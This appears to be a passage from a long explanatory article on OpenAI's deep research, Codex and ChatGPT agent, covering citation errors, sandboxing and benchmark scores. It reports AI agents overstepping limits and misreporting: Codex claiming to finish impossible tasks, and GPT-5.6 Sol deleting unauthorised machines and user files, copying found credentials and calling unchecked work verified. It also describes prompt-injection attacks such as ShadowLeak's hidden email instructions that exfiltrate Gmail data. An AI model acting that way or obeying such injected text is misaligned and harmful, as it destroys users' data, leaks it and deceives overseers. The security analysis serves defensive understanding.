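*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 4,121 links from OpenAI's deep research, taken from an existing set of reports on 100 questions, and found that 10.1% did not work. About two thirds of the dead links had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably led to real pages that later disappeared. The other third, 3.5% of all the links, had no copy and probably never existed, although the archive may have missed a few real pages. For Google's deep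 research agent, 13.3% of links were dead and had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have restricted links to pages the model had actually visited, which would fit its rule against constructing addresses.

A working link often failed to support the sentence it was attached to. *ReportBench* (2025), which asks agents to write academic surveys, found that 78.87% of deep research's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 31.43% for ordinary o3. An average deep research report had 88 cited statements, so at that rate about 19 would have citations that didn't support them. Many of those statements may still have been true, since the same study put deep research's factual accuracy at 95.83%, but readers couldn't confirm them from the sources given.

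Other studies also found weaknesses in the citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's and Google's agents cited less accurately than Perplexity's. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Venkit, Mao and colleagues reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the search and research systems they audited. They also found that deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

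Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, considered omission the hardest error to spot. Readers can catch most invented claims by checking the references, but they can't see an important fact that the agent's searches missed, so an answer can be one-sided even when its citations are perfect. Willison had some great results from the tool, but warned that a long document with headings, citations and confident arguments could make the tool seem more expert than it was.

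Anyone who took a deep research report for a full review of a field would have been badly misled. In *ReportBench*, the agent's surveys contained only about 3% of the references in surveys that experts had published on the same topics. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the agent cited about ten works per report and an academic survey may cite a hundred or more. Even so, only 38.5% of the works it cited were among those the experts had used.

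Later research found similar problems across the field. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 reports from several agents and concluded that the agents generally understood the task but struggled to combine and verify evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) still described current systems as poor at supporting claims with the sources they cite. It traced errors through systems in which one agent coordinates several others. When the underlying models were strong, the coordinating agent mostly made citation errors. In a system with a smaller model, agents invented material at every stage.

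*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability together. An agent that faithfully cites a rumour can therefore score well on citation accuracy.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three other models a tool for testing links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool can't check whether a page supports a claim.

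### Reading private accounts

OpenAI planned from the start to connect deep research to subscription services and companies' internal documents, and connectors later gave it access to private accounts such as Gmail. The agent still only read and reported, but a prompt injection could now reach a user's email.

In June 2025 the security company Radware reported a flaw that it called ShadowLeak. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions in tiny print or in white text on a white background. When deep research went through the inbox, it could follow the hidden instructions and send private data to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards lists it under the title *Zero-Click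 Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack reported by outside researchers. The email looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and told the assistant it had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked 50% of the time in a test where the user asked deep research to go through the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process. In the February 2025 tests, attacks on the released model had succeeded twice in 1,166 attempts. The email was much more persuasive than an order to print "hacked", and it resembled the material the user had asked the agent to look for.

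These attacks undermined the argument that a read-only agent needs no approvals. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, an agent reads a customer's record and then searches the web for background on the customer's company. A web page contains hidden instructions to include the record in the next search. The agent is still only searching, but the search leaks the record. OpenAI advises developers to do the public research first, then start a second run with access to the private data but not the web.

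ChatGPT users got a different protection. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent may automatically open an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing someone's private data is very unlikely to pass. If the check fails, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere.

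By March 2026, this protection covered deep research's searches as well as the pages it opened. When the system detects that a step would send information from the conversation to an outside party, it either blocks the step or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The check does not make a page's contents trustworthy, so a hostile page could still distort the report.

### Later versions

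OpenAI made deep research available to many more people during 2025. Pro subscribers had 100 queries a month at launch. In April OpenAI added a cheaper version based on o4-mini and raised the monthly limits to 250 for Pro, 25 for Plus and 5 for free users. OpenAI automatically switched users to the cheaper version once they had used up their allowance of the full one. The original product remained available after ChatGPT agent took over its functions in July.

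On 10 February 2026 OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app or service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for linking models to outside data. Users could also restrict searches to sites they trusted, watch the research in progress and interrupt it with corrections. Restricting searches to trusted sites addresses the earlier difficulty with rumours, provided the user knows which sites are reliable. The underlying model changed to GPT-5.2, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported, so the accuracy figures from 2025 do not describe the current product.

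ChatGPT now also proposes a research plan, which users can edit to correct misunderstandings before the long wait begins.

Access to private data became more automatic. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users chose which connected apps the agent could use. By November, the agent could use eligible connected apps automatically if their permissions and the workspace's settings allowed it. Deep research can only read from these apps, and users can adjust its sources during a run. But someone who connected an account months ago for another purpose may not remember that the agent can now read it.

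For people with especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting entirely disables features where the company can't give a strong guarantee that data will stay safe. Deep research is one of these features.

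## Codex: an agent that writes code and has its work reviewed

Programmers could check Codex's work by reading every line it had changed and running the program. This was more direct than checking a deep research report, which required following its links. OpenAI designed the May 2025 cloud version of Codex around the programmer's review and kept the agent in a sealed container until that review.

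Later versions could go online or work on the user's own computer, where an agent can do damage before anyone reviews its work. In July 2026 several users reported that Codex had deleted their files or data.

### One task from request to review

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder of code with a record of past changes. The program Git keeps the record, and many teams store their repositories on the website GitHub. A Codex user connected a GitHub repository, typed a request and clicked "Code", or clicked "Ask" for a question about the existing code. Willison noted on launch day that Ask started faster because it needed only a read-only copy. A coding task went through five steps:

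1. Codex copied the repository into a new container on OpenAI's servers. A setup script chosen by the user installed any other software the project needed. The container was online during this step.
2. OpenAI cut the internet connection, and the model, codex-1, took control.
3. codex-1 read and edited files and ran commands, including the project's tests. If a test failed, it could change the code and run the test again.
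4. codex-1 committed its changes, which means that it saved them in the container's copy of the project history.
5. The user received a summary and a diff, a view of the lines the agent had added and removed.

The user could then ask for revisions, copy the change to their own computer, or turn it into a pull request, a proposal that others on the project can review before accepting it. Willison put the usual wait at 8 to 10 minutes. Users could watch the agent work, but in the first version they couldn't correct it partway through. That version also couldn't take images as input, which made it less useful for work on a website's appearance.

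OpenAI illustrated the result with a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. One of its functions works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. It gave the right answer when a user combined three parts directly, but if the user had combined two of them first, it wrongly treated those two as dependent on each other. This is a good task for Codex because the bug report includes the wrong output and makes the right one clear, so the agent can test its repair.

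OpenAI trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, aiming for code that passed its tests and matched the style human programmers prefer. It showed a fix by codex-1 beside one by ordinary o3 and wrote that codex-1 consistently made cleaner changes. Style matters here because somebody has to read the diff, and unnecessary edits take time to read and can hide a mistake.

The training seems to have changed the style of codex-1's work more than its ability. OpenAI tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects whose solutions are scored by running tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1's performance as similar to that of the o3 model announced in December 2024. OpenAI left out 23 of the problems because it couldn't run them on its own systems, so the result is not strictly comparable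 with scores on all 500.

### AGENTS.md files and the system message

AGENTS.md is a text file in which people can tell Codex how to run a project's tests and which conventions to follow. A large project can have several of these files, each of which applies to its own folder and everything below it. If two files conflict, codex-1 follows the one deeper in the project, and a direct request from the user overrides both.

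OpenAI published the system message that codex-1 received before each task. If an AGENTS.md file lists checks, codex-1 must run all of them after its last change and do its best to make them pass. This applies even when it has only edited documentation. A user who is short of time can tell it to skip the checks.

The system message also requires codex-1 to commit all its changes in Git and forbids it from starting a new branch (a parallel version of the project) or altering earlier commits. The project's history therefore stays intact, and the user can compare the new version with earlier ones or discard it.

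The final message from codex-1 must cite file and line numbers for statements about the code and terminal output for statements about test results. A user who reads that all tests passed can check this in the log. These citations are easier to rely on than deep research's because they refer to a record of what happened in the container rather than to someone else's web page. But a passing test proves only that the code does what the test checks, and in many tasks codex-1 also writes the tests.

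An attacker could also exploit AGENTS.md files, because codex-1 is instructed to obey them and anyone who can add a file to the project can write one. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injections could still come from the repository, from other software the project used, or from the environment the user had set up. The sealed container limited what such an attack could achieve.

### Why Codex did not have to ask

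Operator asked for approval before it placed an order because the shop would act on the order at once. Nothing codex-1 did in its container affected the original project, so one review at the end could replace a series of confirmations. A user who disliked the result could discard it and lose only the waiting time.

This made it practical to run several agents at once, which OpenAI recommended after its early trials. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests. Superhuman, which makes an email program, let product managers use it for small changes, with an engineer needed only for code review. When several agents run at once, the reviewer's time becomes the limit, because five agents can produce five diffs in the time it takes to read one carefully.

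OpenAI wrote that it was still essential for users to review and validate all code the agent wrote before using it. The code can contain ordinary bugs or security holes, and a successful prompt injection could add a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. The agent's account of its own work can also be false.

OpenAI ran into this last problem in early testing. When given an extremely difficult or impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist, Codex often claimed to have finished. OpenAI responded by building training tasks in which key files were missing from the container or the request was about a different repository from the one Codex had. During reinforcement learning, codex-1 lost reward when its report did not match its actions and gained reward for admitting that something was missing or uncertain.

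On a set of artificial tasks of this kind, the share in which the agent correctly said it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%. However, codex-1 still failed to say so in about one impossible task out of seven. A user who reads only the summary would miss these cases, but the diff should show that the change is missing.

OpenAI also trained codex-1 to refuse requests for malicious software while still helping with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system. It refused 97% of a large set of artificial test requests and 98% of a smaller set that OpenAI's policy experts chose. OpenAI ran two monitors on users' requests, one for malicious software and one for other forbidden tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. Because the container was offline, nobody could use codex-1 to attack another computer directly.

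### What changed when Codex could go online

In June 2025, OpenAI began letting users connect codex-1 to the internet. Three months later, its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers codex-1's successor, GPT-5-Codex, explained the decision. The strict early sandbox had reduced risk while OpenAI gathered feedback, and users said they understood the dangers and wanted to choose for themselves.

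Most projects depend on software from elsewhere, and a user could easily forget to include some of it in the setup script. An agent without internet access can't download the missing software, so it may be unable to run the program or its tests.

Users choose the level of access for each project and can approve or block particular sites. OpenAI advised them to limit the agent to web requests that fetch information without changing anything on the server. Even these requests can leak data, as the attacks on deep research showed. OpenAI also warned that the agent might expose passwords or copy code whose licence restricts its use.

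Internet access made the user's final review less effective, because a diff lists only changes to the project's files. It wouldn't show that the agent had sent those files to a stranger. The user might find the command in Codex's log, but the data would already have been sent. In May, OpenAI had said that the offline container prevented the agent from accidentally flooding a website with requests or destroying data in a remote database. Users who turned on internet access took on both risks.

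### Codex on the user's own computer

In May 2025 OpenAI gave Codex CLI a faster default model, codex-mini, a version of o4-mini. By September Codex could also work inside code editors, and GPT-5-Codex ran both there and in the cloud.

On a personal computer, Codex edits the user's actual files instead of a copy. When OpenAI launched the cloud version, it warned that if Codex ran locally, a mistake could disrupt the computer's settings or destroy data in any folder the agent could change.

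When Codex runs on a user's computer, a sandbox by default lets its commands change files only in the current project's folder and blocks them from using the network. The operating system enforces both limits, using built-in features called Seatbelt on a Mac and seccomp and Landlock on Linux. If the agent tries to delete a photograph in another folder, the operating system blocks the command regardless of the model's reasoning. OpenAI still described its Windows sandbox as experimental in November 2025 and dropped that label in December, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

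The sandbox does not protect the project from the agent, because Codex has to change the project to do its job. The sandbox blocks some useful commands, such as those that download software. When a command fails for this reason, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox, where it has full access to the computer.

Approval settings determine how often Codex asks such questions. Users can have it stop and ask, or they can avoid interruptions by turning on full access, which removes the sandbox. They can also write their own rules, and a company's administrators can set rules for its staff.

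Approval requests have the same weakness as Operator's confirmations, and a long coding task may involve hundreds of commands, many of them hard to read. Someone who leaves the agent working overnight can't answer approval requests.

OpenAI's alternative is auto review, in which a second model examines risky actions in the user's place and can reject them. This makes long unattended tasks possible without removing every check. Operator's monitor instead paused the task and left the decision to a person. Unlike the sandbox, auto review depends on a model's judgment of each case, which can be wrong. The same command to delete a folder may be what the user wants in one case and a disaster in another.

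### Tests for injected instructions and destroyed work

OpenAI ran two tests on several Codex models. One measured how often the model ignored prompt injections while coding, and the other measured how often it avoided destroying the user's changes.

| Model | OpenAI's report | Ignored coding injections | Avoided destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May 2025 | 98% | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | 98% | 66% |
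| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | – | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | – | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 (retest) | – | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 83% |

The injections included attempts to make the model abandon its task or do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. These are crude attacks, much like the ones OpenAI had used on deep research. A score of 98% means that one in fifty attacks succeeded, which mattered less while codex-1 was offline.

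GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 100%, so the test could no longer show any improvement, and OpenAI did not repeat it for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI tested its general models with other attacks, placed in the results that a model gets back from its tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released that July, resisted all the known attacks through connectors and 91% of a stronger set aimed at web search and other tools. GPT-5.1 had resisted 42% of the stronger set and GPT-5.4 had resisted 70%. About one in eleven of the stronger attacks still worked on Sol. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, as significantly more robust than Sol.

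OpenAI developed the test for destructive actions after noticing that when Codex models came across changes they had not made, they became more likely to try something destructive, such as reverting those changes. Programmers often keep editing a project while Codex works on it. Vague requests could also lead to destructive actions. A user who asks an agent to "clean the folder" may want it to remove a few temporary files, but some commands that do this delete everything Git has not recorded.

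OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained the agent to leave a user's edits alone. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it preserved them. The score rose modestly, from 70% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 75% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The larger rise came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the same kind of training and an extra safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company added instructions to Codex CLI so that the model would settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Asking the user apparently helped more than another round of training, although the model had also changed.

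For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions because it wanted the models to work more independently. It tried to train the caution into them instead. Sol scored 83%, slightly below GPT-5.5. The two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, scored 81% and 73%.

OpenAI also counted how often a model both protected the user's changes and finished the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 each did both in 44% of the tests. In another 39%, then, Sol protected the user's changes but did not finish the task correctly. OpenAI made these tasks difficult and planted the conflicting changes on purpose, so the figures do not measure the failure rate in everyday use.

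### Warning signs before the release of Sol

OpenAI simulated Sol's use inside the company to estimate how it would behave in ordinary work. It cut off records of real coding sessions partway and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so no real files were at risk. A monitor then rated the behaviour in each continuation from 0 to 4.

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or switching off monitoring systems. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol, although it described the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42% of the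 time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The system card describes three incidents from internal use. In the first, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, identified by name. Sol could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost. In the second, a job could not read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to a different machine. In the third, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

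OpenAI attributed this behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and its loose reading of instructions, which it took to permit anything the user had not clearly forbidden. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible. Persistence helps an agent find the cause when a test keeps failing, but in these incidents it led Sol to exceed the limits the user had set.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch some of this. OpenAI found that Sol wrote about planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect. False claims of success were harder to detect. When its tools had failed, Sol often planned in its reasoning to be open about the problem, but then presented unchecked work as finished in its answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the false claim.

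OpenAI published these findings on 9 July 2026. It advised people who used GPT-5.6 for coding to supervise it, particularly on long tasks, which are the ones people most want to leave to an agent.

### The file deletions of July 2026

Within about a week, users were reporting losses of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* collected three cases. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, wrote that Sol had removed "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said that Sol had damaged a live database. In his screenshot, the agent wrote that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which emptied the database's tables. A third user, Kudish, recovered his data from backups and said Sol needed to be "toned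 down".

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, responded in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. The team had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often in full access mode with both the sandbox and auto review off. Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full access.

The error involved `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder. Sol tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder to work in. When it later tried to delete the temporary folder, it deleted `$HOME` instead. This could happen, for example, if the new value applied in one terminal session and the delete command ran in another, where `$HOME` still pointed to the real folder with the user's documents.

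With the default sandbox on, the operating system would have refused the command, because the personal folder is normally outside the project. The users who lost files had removed that protection, but OpenAI did not treat this as a full excuse. In a part of the statement that Slashdot reproduced, Sottiaux wrote that the system should not behave this way even in full access mode.

His explanation does not fit every case. Lemos lost database tables after a test run, with no confusion over a temporary folder, and Sottiaux said only that the `$HOME` error was the most common pattern. The reports also don't show how often deletions happen. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* says OpenAI called them extremely rare, but the handful of investigated reports is a minimum count, because some people who lose files never report it.

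Similar accidents had happened before Sol. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a student described asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project, using a model they called GPT Codex 5.4. Codex instead began deleting everything on the drive, and the student noticed only when error messages appeared for protected system files. The student reported losing about 700 GB. Nobody has confirmed the story, and the post does not give the permission settings.

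OpenAI promised to change the model's standing instructions, direct more users to safer permission modes, and add protections to the software around the model. In August it changed Codex so that a deletion command checks its target before it runs, as Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported. This check addresses the `$HOME` error directly, without relying on the model to avoid it. The check would probably not have saved Lemos's database, because a test run emptied the database, not a deletion command.

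OpenAI reported that in its tests the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. In one new test, a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could make progress by going beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. OpenAI ran this test without Sol's usual safeguards, so its customers would have met the problem less often.

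### From code to office work

Codex's models became less specialised as they improved. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks in mathematics, research, medicine and computer use as well as programming. It was also the first model OpenAI trained for compaction, in which the model condenses what has happened so far when its context is full and continues from the shorter version. This lets it work through millions of tokens (word fragments) in a single task. GPT-5.3-Codex added more general professional knowledge, and users could now redirect it while it worked.

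By September 2026, OpenAI offered the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to programmers in Codex and to office workers in ChatGPT Work, an agent based on Codex technology. OpenAI says Astra can use a computer to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in the user's email. It can also analyse scientific data, build a website and then test it in a browser.

Some of this can be supervised the way Codex was in 2025. An agent can draft a report or analyse a table in a closed environment, and the user can read the result before sending it to anyone. But there are no automatic tests for whether a report is persuasive or a summary is fair, so the user has more to check than a programmer does.

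An agent's work on calendars and customer records is harder to supervise this way. An invitation reaches other people as soon as the agent sends it, and a web form has no diff to approve afterwards. For these tasks OpenAI returned to the method it had used with Operator, training the GPT-5.6 models to follow a written policy and ask for confirmation before high-risk steps on a computer. OpenAI can update the policy quickly, and outside developers can adapt it to their own products.

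## ChatGPT agent: Operator and deep research merged

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, a year before ChatGPT Work. It was OpenAI's first attempt at a single agent for both office work and errands, and it could read at length like deep research and click through websites like Operator. It set records on several benchmarks, but about three quarters of its weekly users left within months, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it.

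### Why OpenAI merged the two

Operator worked from screenshots, so it had to scroll through a long article one screen at a time. It also couldn't analyse much material or write a detailed report. Deep research could read the same article quickly, but it couldn't set the filters on a property site or log in to a newspaper's archive. In the launch video, as quoted in Timothy B. Lee's review, OpenAI researcher Casey Chu called the two approaches "deeply complementary".

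The split also confused users, who often gave Operator requests that suited deep research better. Someone who wanted to compare three hotels might have chosen Operator because it could visit the hotels' sites, then waited while it scrolled through reviews. Lee thought ordinary users did not want to learn each product's strengths and wanted ChatGPT to find the best method.

Some requests need both agents, so sending each request to one or the other would not have solved the problem. One of OpenAI's examples, planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, requires reading about recipes and then shopping. OpenAI therefore trained one model to use all the tools. Zhiqing Sun, another OpenAI researcher, said in the launch video that the company had created hard tasks that required all of them. Through reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model learned how and when to use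 each tool.

ChatGPT agent could also produce editable spreadsheets and slides, which neither earlier product could. Operator, as VentureBeat pointed out, worked only with websites, while deep research produced reports. OpenAI described slide creation as a beta feature and said the formatting could look rudimentary.

### One computer, several tools

ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, with these tools:

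| Tool | Use | Main limit at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Visual browser | Clicking, typing and scrolling on websites, through screenshots | Slow for long texts |
| Text browser | Searching and reading pages as plain text | Poor at interactive or highly visual pages |
| Terminal | Running code, analysing data, making slides and spreadsheets | Could download only images and certain datasets |
| Direct API access | Exchanging data with other software without a web page | Works only where a service offers an API |
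| Connectors | Finding information in accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub | Could read but not change anything |

The tools shared files and the context of the task. The agent could download a spreadsheet in a browser, edit it with a terminal command, and open the result in the visual browser to check how it looked. When the products were separate, a user who wanted Operator to act on a deep research report had to copy the findings over by hand.

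Users could follow the work through a running on-screen commentary. They could also interrupt with new instructions, ask for a progress summary, or stop the agent and keep its partial results. ChatGPT agent could ask for missing details partway through a task, whereas deep research had asked all its questions before it started.

ChatGPT agent also added a cryptographic signature to every request it sent to a website, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT. Site owners could use the signature to confirm that a visit came from ChatGPT, then admit or block it. Without the signature, the agent could look much like a person using Chrome.

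### A client briefing from start to finish

Another of OpenAI's examples was to look at the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on upcoming client meetings from recent news. With the tools in the table, the task might go like this:

1. The user selects agent mode and types the request. The agent reads the week's appointments through a calendar connector and picks out the client meetings. If it can't tell who a client is, it can ask.
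2. It looks for news about each client in the text browser, because articles are mostly text.
3. One client publishes its sales figures in an interactive chart. The agent switches to the visual browser and selects the right dates.
4. A trade journal has a useful article for subscribers only. The agent pauses, and the user takes over the browser to log in. The agent captures no screenshots until the user hands control back.
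5. The agent downloads a table of figures in the browser, calculates the client's growth in the terminal and adds the result to a slide.
6. It delivers the briefing, with links or screenshots as sources.

The agent only reads and writes files on its own computer here, so it has no reason to ask for approval. If the user then asked it to move one of the meetings, the user would have to log in to the calendar's website through takeover mode, because the connector let the agent read a calendar but not change it. The agent would then make the change by clicking, and OpenAI had trained it to ask for approval before finalising such an action. Emailing the client would also require a login, and watch mode would pause the agent if the user stopped supervising.

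Because connectors were read-only, an attacker could not use prompt injection to send an email through the Gmail connector, but could still try to extract private information through the browser. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a group's calendars and recent emails. While reading about restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to another site. OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps that a task needed and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

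### Restrictions at launch

OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to many more people than Operator and gave it more private data to work with, so it added several restrictions.

OpenAI turned off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that attackers might otherwise have tried to extract those facts through prompt injection. This made the agent safer but less convenient. For example, a user who had told ChatGPT about a nut allergy would have to mention it again when asking the agent to buy food.

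The terminal could send only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and files, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. This restriction guarded against the kind of data theft that internet access had made possible in Codex. Unlike Codex users, ChatGPT agent's users could not choose how much access to allow. The agent could still bring in other files through its browser and work on them in the terminal.

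OpenAI also applied extra safeguards against biological misuse because, as a precaution, it treated the model as High capability in that area.

Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 requests a month and Plus subscribers 40, and both could use credits for more. Answering the agent's questions or logging in to a site did not count towards the limit, but every run of a scheduled task did. A briefing scheduled for every morning would therefore use about 30 of a Plus subscriber's 40 requests.

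Demand was higher than OpenAI had expected. The company had promised Plus and Team subscribers access in the few days after the launch, but BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* reported that it had delayed their rollout, which was now due to begin the following Monday. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait longer. OpenAI said it was still working on access there but didn't explain why it was delayed. It later extended agent mode to every country where it offered ChatGPT.

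In companies with an Enterprise subscription, agent mode was off until an administrator enabled it. Their compliance logs recorded conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, so administrators could not see every page it had visited.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI reported large improvements over its earlier models. Its main public results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
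|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 41.6% | Deep research: 26.6% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 68.9% | Deep research: 51.5% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | Unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days | 27.4% | – |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets based on real cases | 45.5% | Copilot in Excel: 20.0%; people: 71.3% |

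The 41.6% score on Humanity's Last Exam is based on one attempt per question. OpenAI also ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the answer with the highest self-reported confidence, which raised the score to 44.4%. A product could use this method because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it takes up to eight times the computation for a gain of 2.8 points.

OpenAI blocked sites where the agent might find the answers, as it had with deep research. This time a second model also checked everything the agent's tools returned. OpenAI marked an attempt wrong if it had turned up a page whose main purpose was to give the answer.

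The FrontierMath score is harder to interpret because OpenAI had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions in these tiers, and could have trained the model on them or on similar ones. Access does not prove that it did, but a separate score for the other 53 questions would have helped settle this, and OpenAI published only the combined score. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, graded the answers.

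The comparison with OpenAI's older models on FrontierMath was also uneven. ChatGPT agent had a browser and a terminal and could use up to 128,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI had tested o3 and o4-mini with a limit of 100,000 tokens and no browser or terminal, although both models could run Python scripts.

On SpreadsheetBench, the agent scored 45.5% when it could edit the Excel file directly and 35.3% when it could not. These figures use the more lenient of the benchmark's two scoring rules. OpenAI ran the test with LibreOffice on a Mac, while the original evaluation used Excel on Windows. GPT-4o scored 16.8% in OpenAI's set-up and 18.4% in the original, so the change of software probably did not inflate the agent's score. The agent did better at changing individual cells (50.6%) than whole sheets (37.5%), and people also found whole sheets harder.

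ChatGPT agent did slightly worse than an older model, o3 with browsing, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It answered 91.4% correctly and 7.9% incorrectly, compared with 95.4% and 4.6% for o3. OpenAI looked at some of the errors and found that the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible faults in the answer key, for example where Wikipedia may be wrong. That may explain part of the gap, but the agent also did worse on questions about people, answering 4.3% incorrectly compared with 2.4% for o3.

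Small error rates matter in office work. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) noticed the phrase "it got 98% of the numbers right" in the launch demonstrations and asked whether that was good or a "deal-killer". In a spreadsheet with 100 figures, two would be wrong. The user wouldn't know which two, so might have to check all 100.

Newer models have passed these scores. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 88.0% on BrowseComp, according to a table in R&D World (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 52.2% and 84.4%.

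### Independent tests and reviews

Lee tested ChatGPT agent the day after its launch. In June he had given Operator a picture of a shopping list and asked it to fill an online basket with the marked items. It misread some of them, and even after he corrected the list it put only 13 of the 16 items in the basket. ChatGPT agent transcribed 15 of the 16, missing the onions, and eventually added all 15 to the basket.

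But a security check stopped it first. The shop, Harris Teeter, belongs to Kroger, and its login page is on Kroger's website. The agent gave up after six minutes, reporting that its browser had blocked the page. According to the error message, the user had never asked to log in to Kroger. Lee concluded that OpenAI was comparing each web address with the conversation to catch an agent that strayed from its task. He told the agent to let him log in to Harris Teeter, and it continued. A similar check interfered when he asked for a replacement light bulb from Amazon.

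Lee found the agent much better than Operator but still not reliable enough to trust. He doubted that many people would shop with it even if it became more reliable. It could not know which peanut butter he liked unless he wrote that down, and choosing the groceries himself would be easier. With memory off, the agent also couldn't learn such preferences from earlier conversations.

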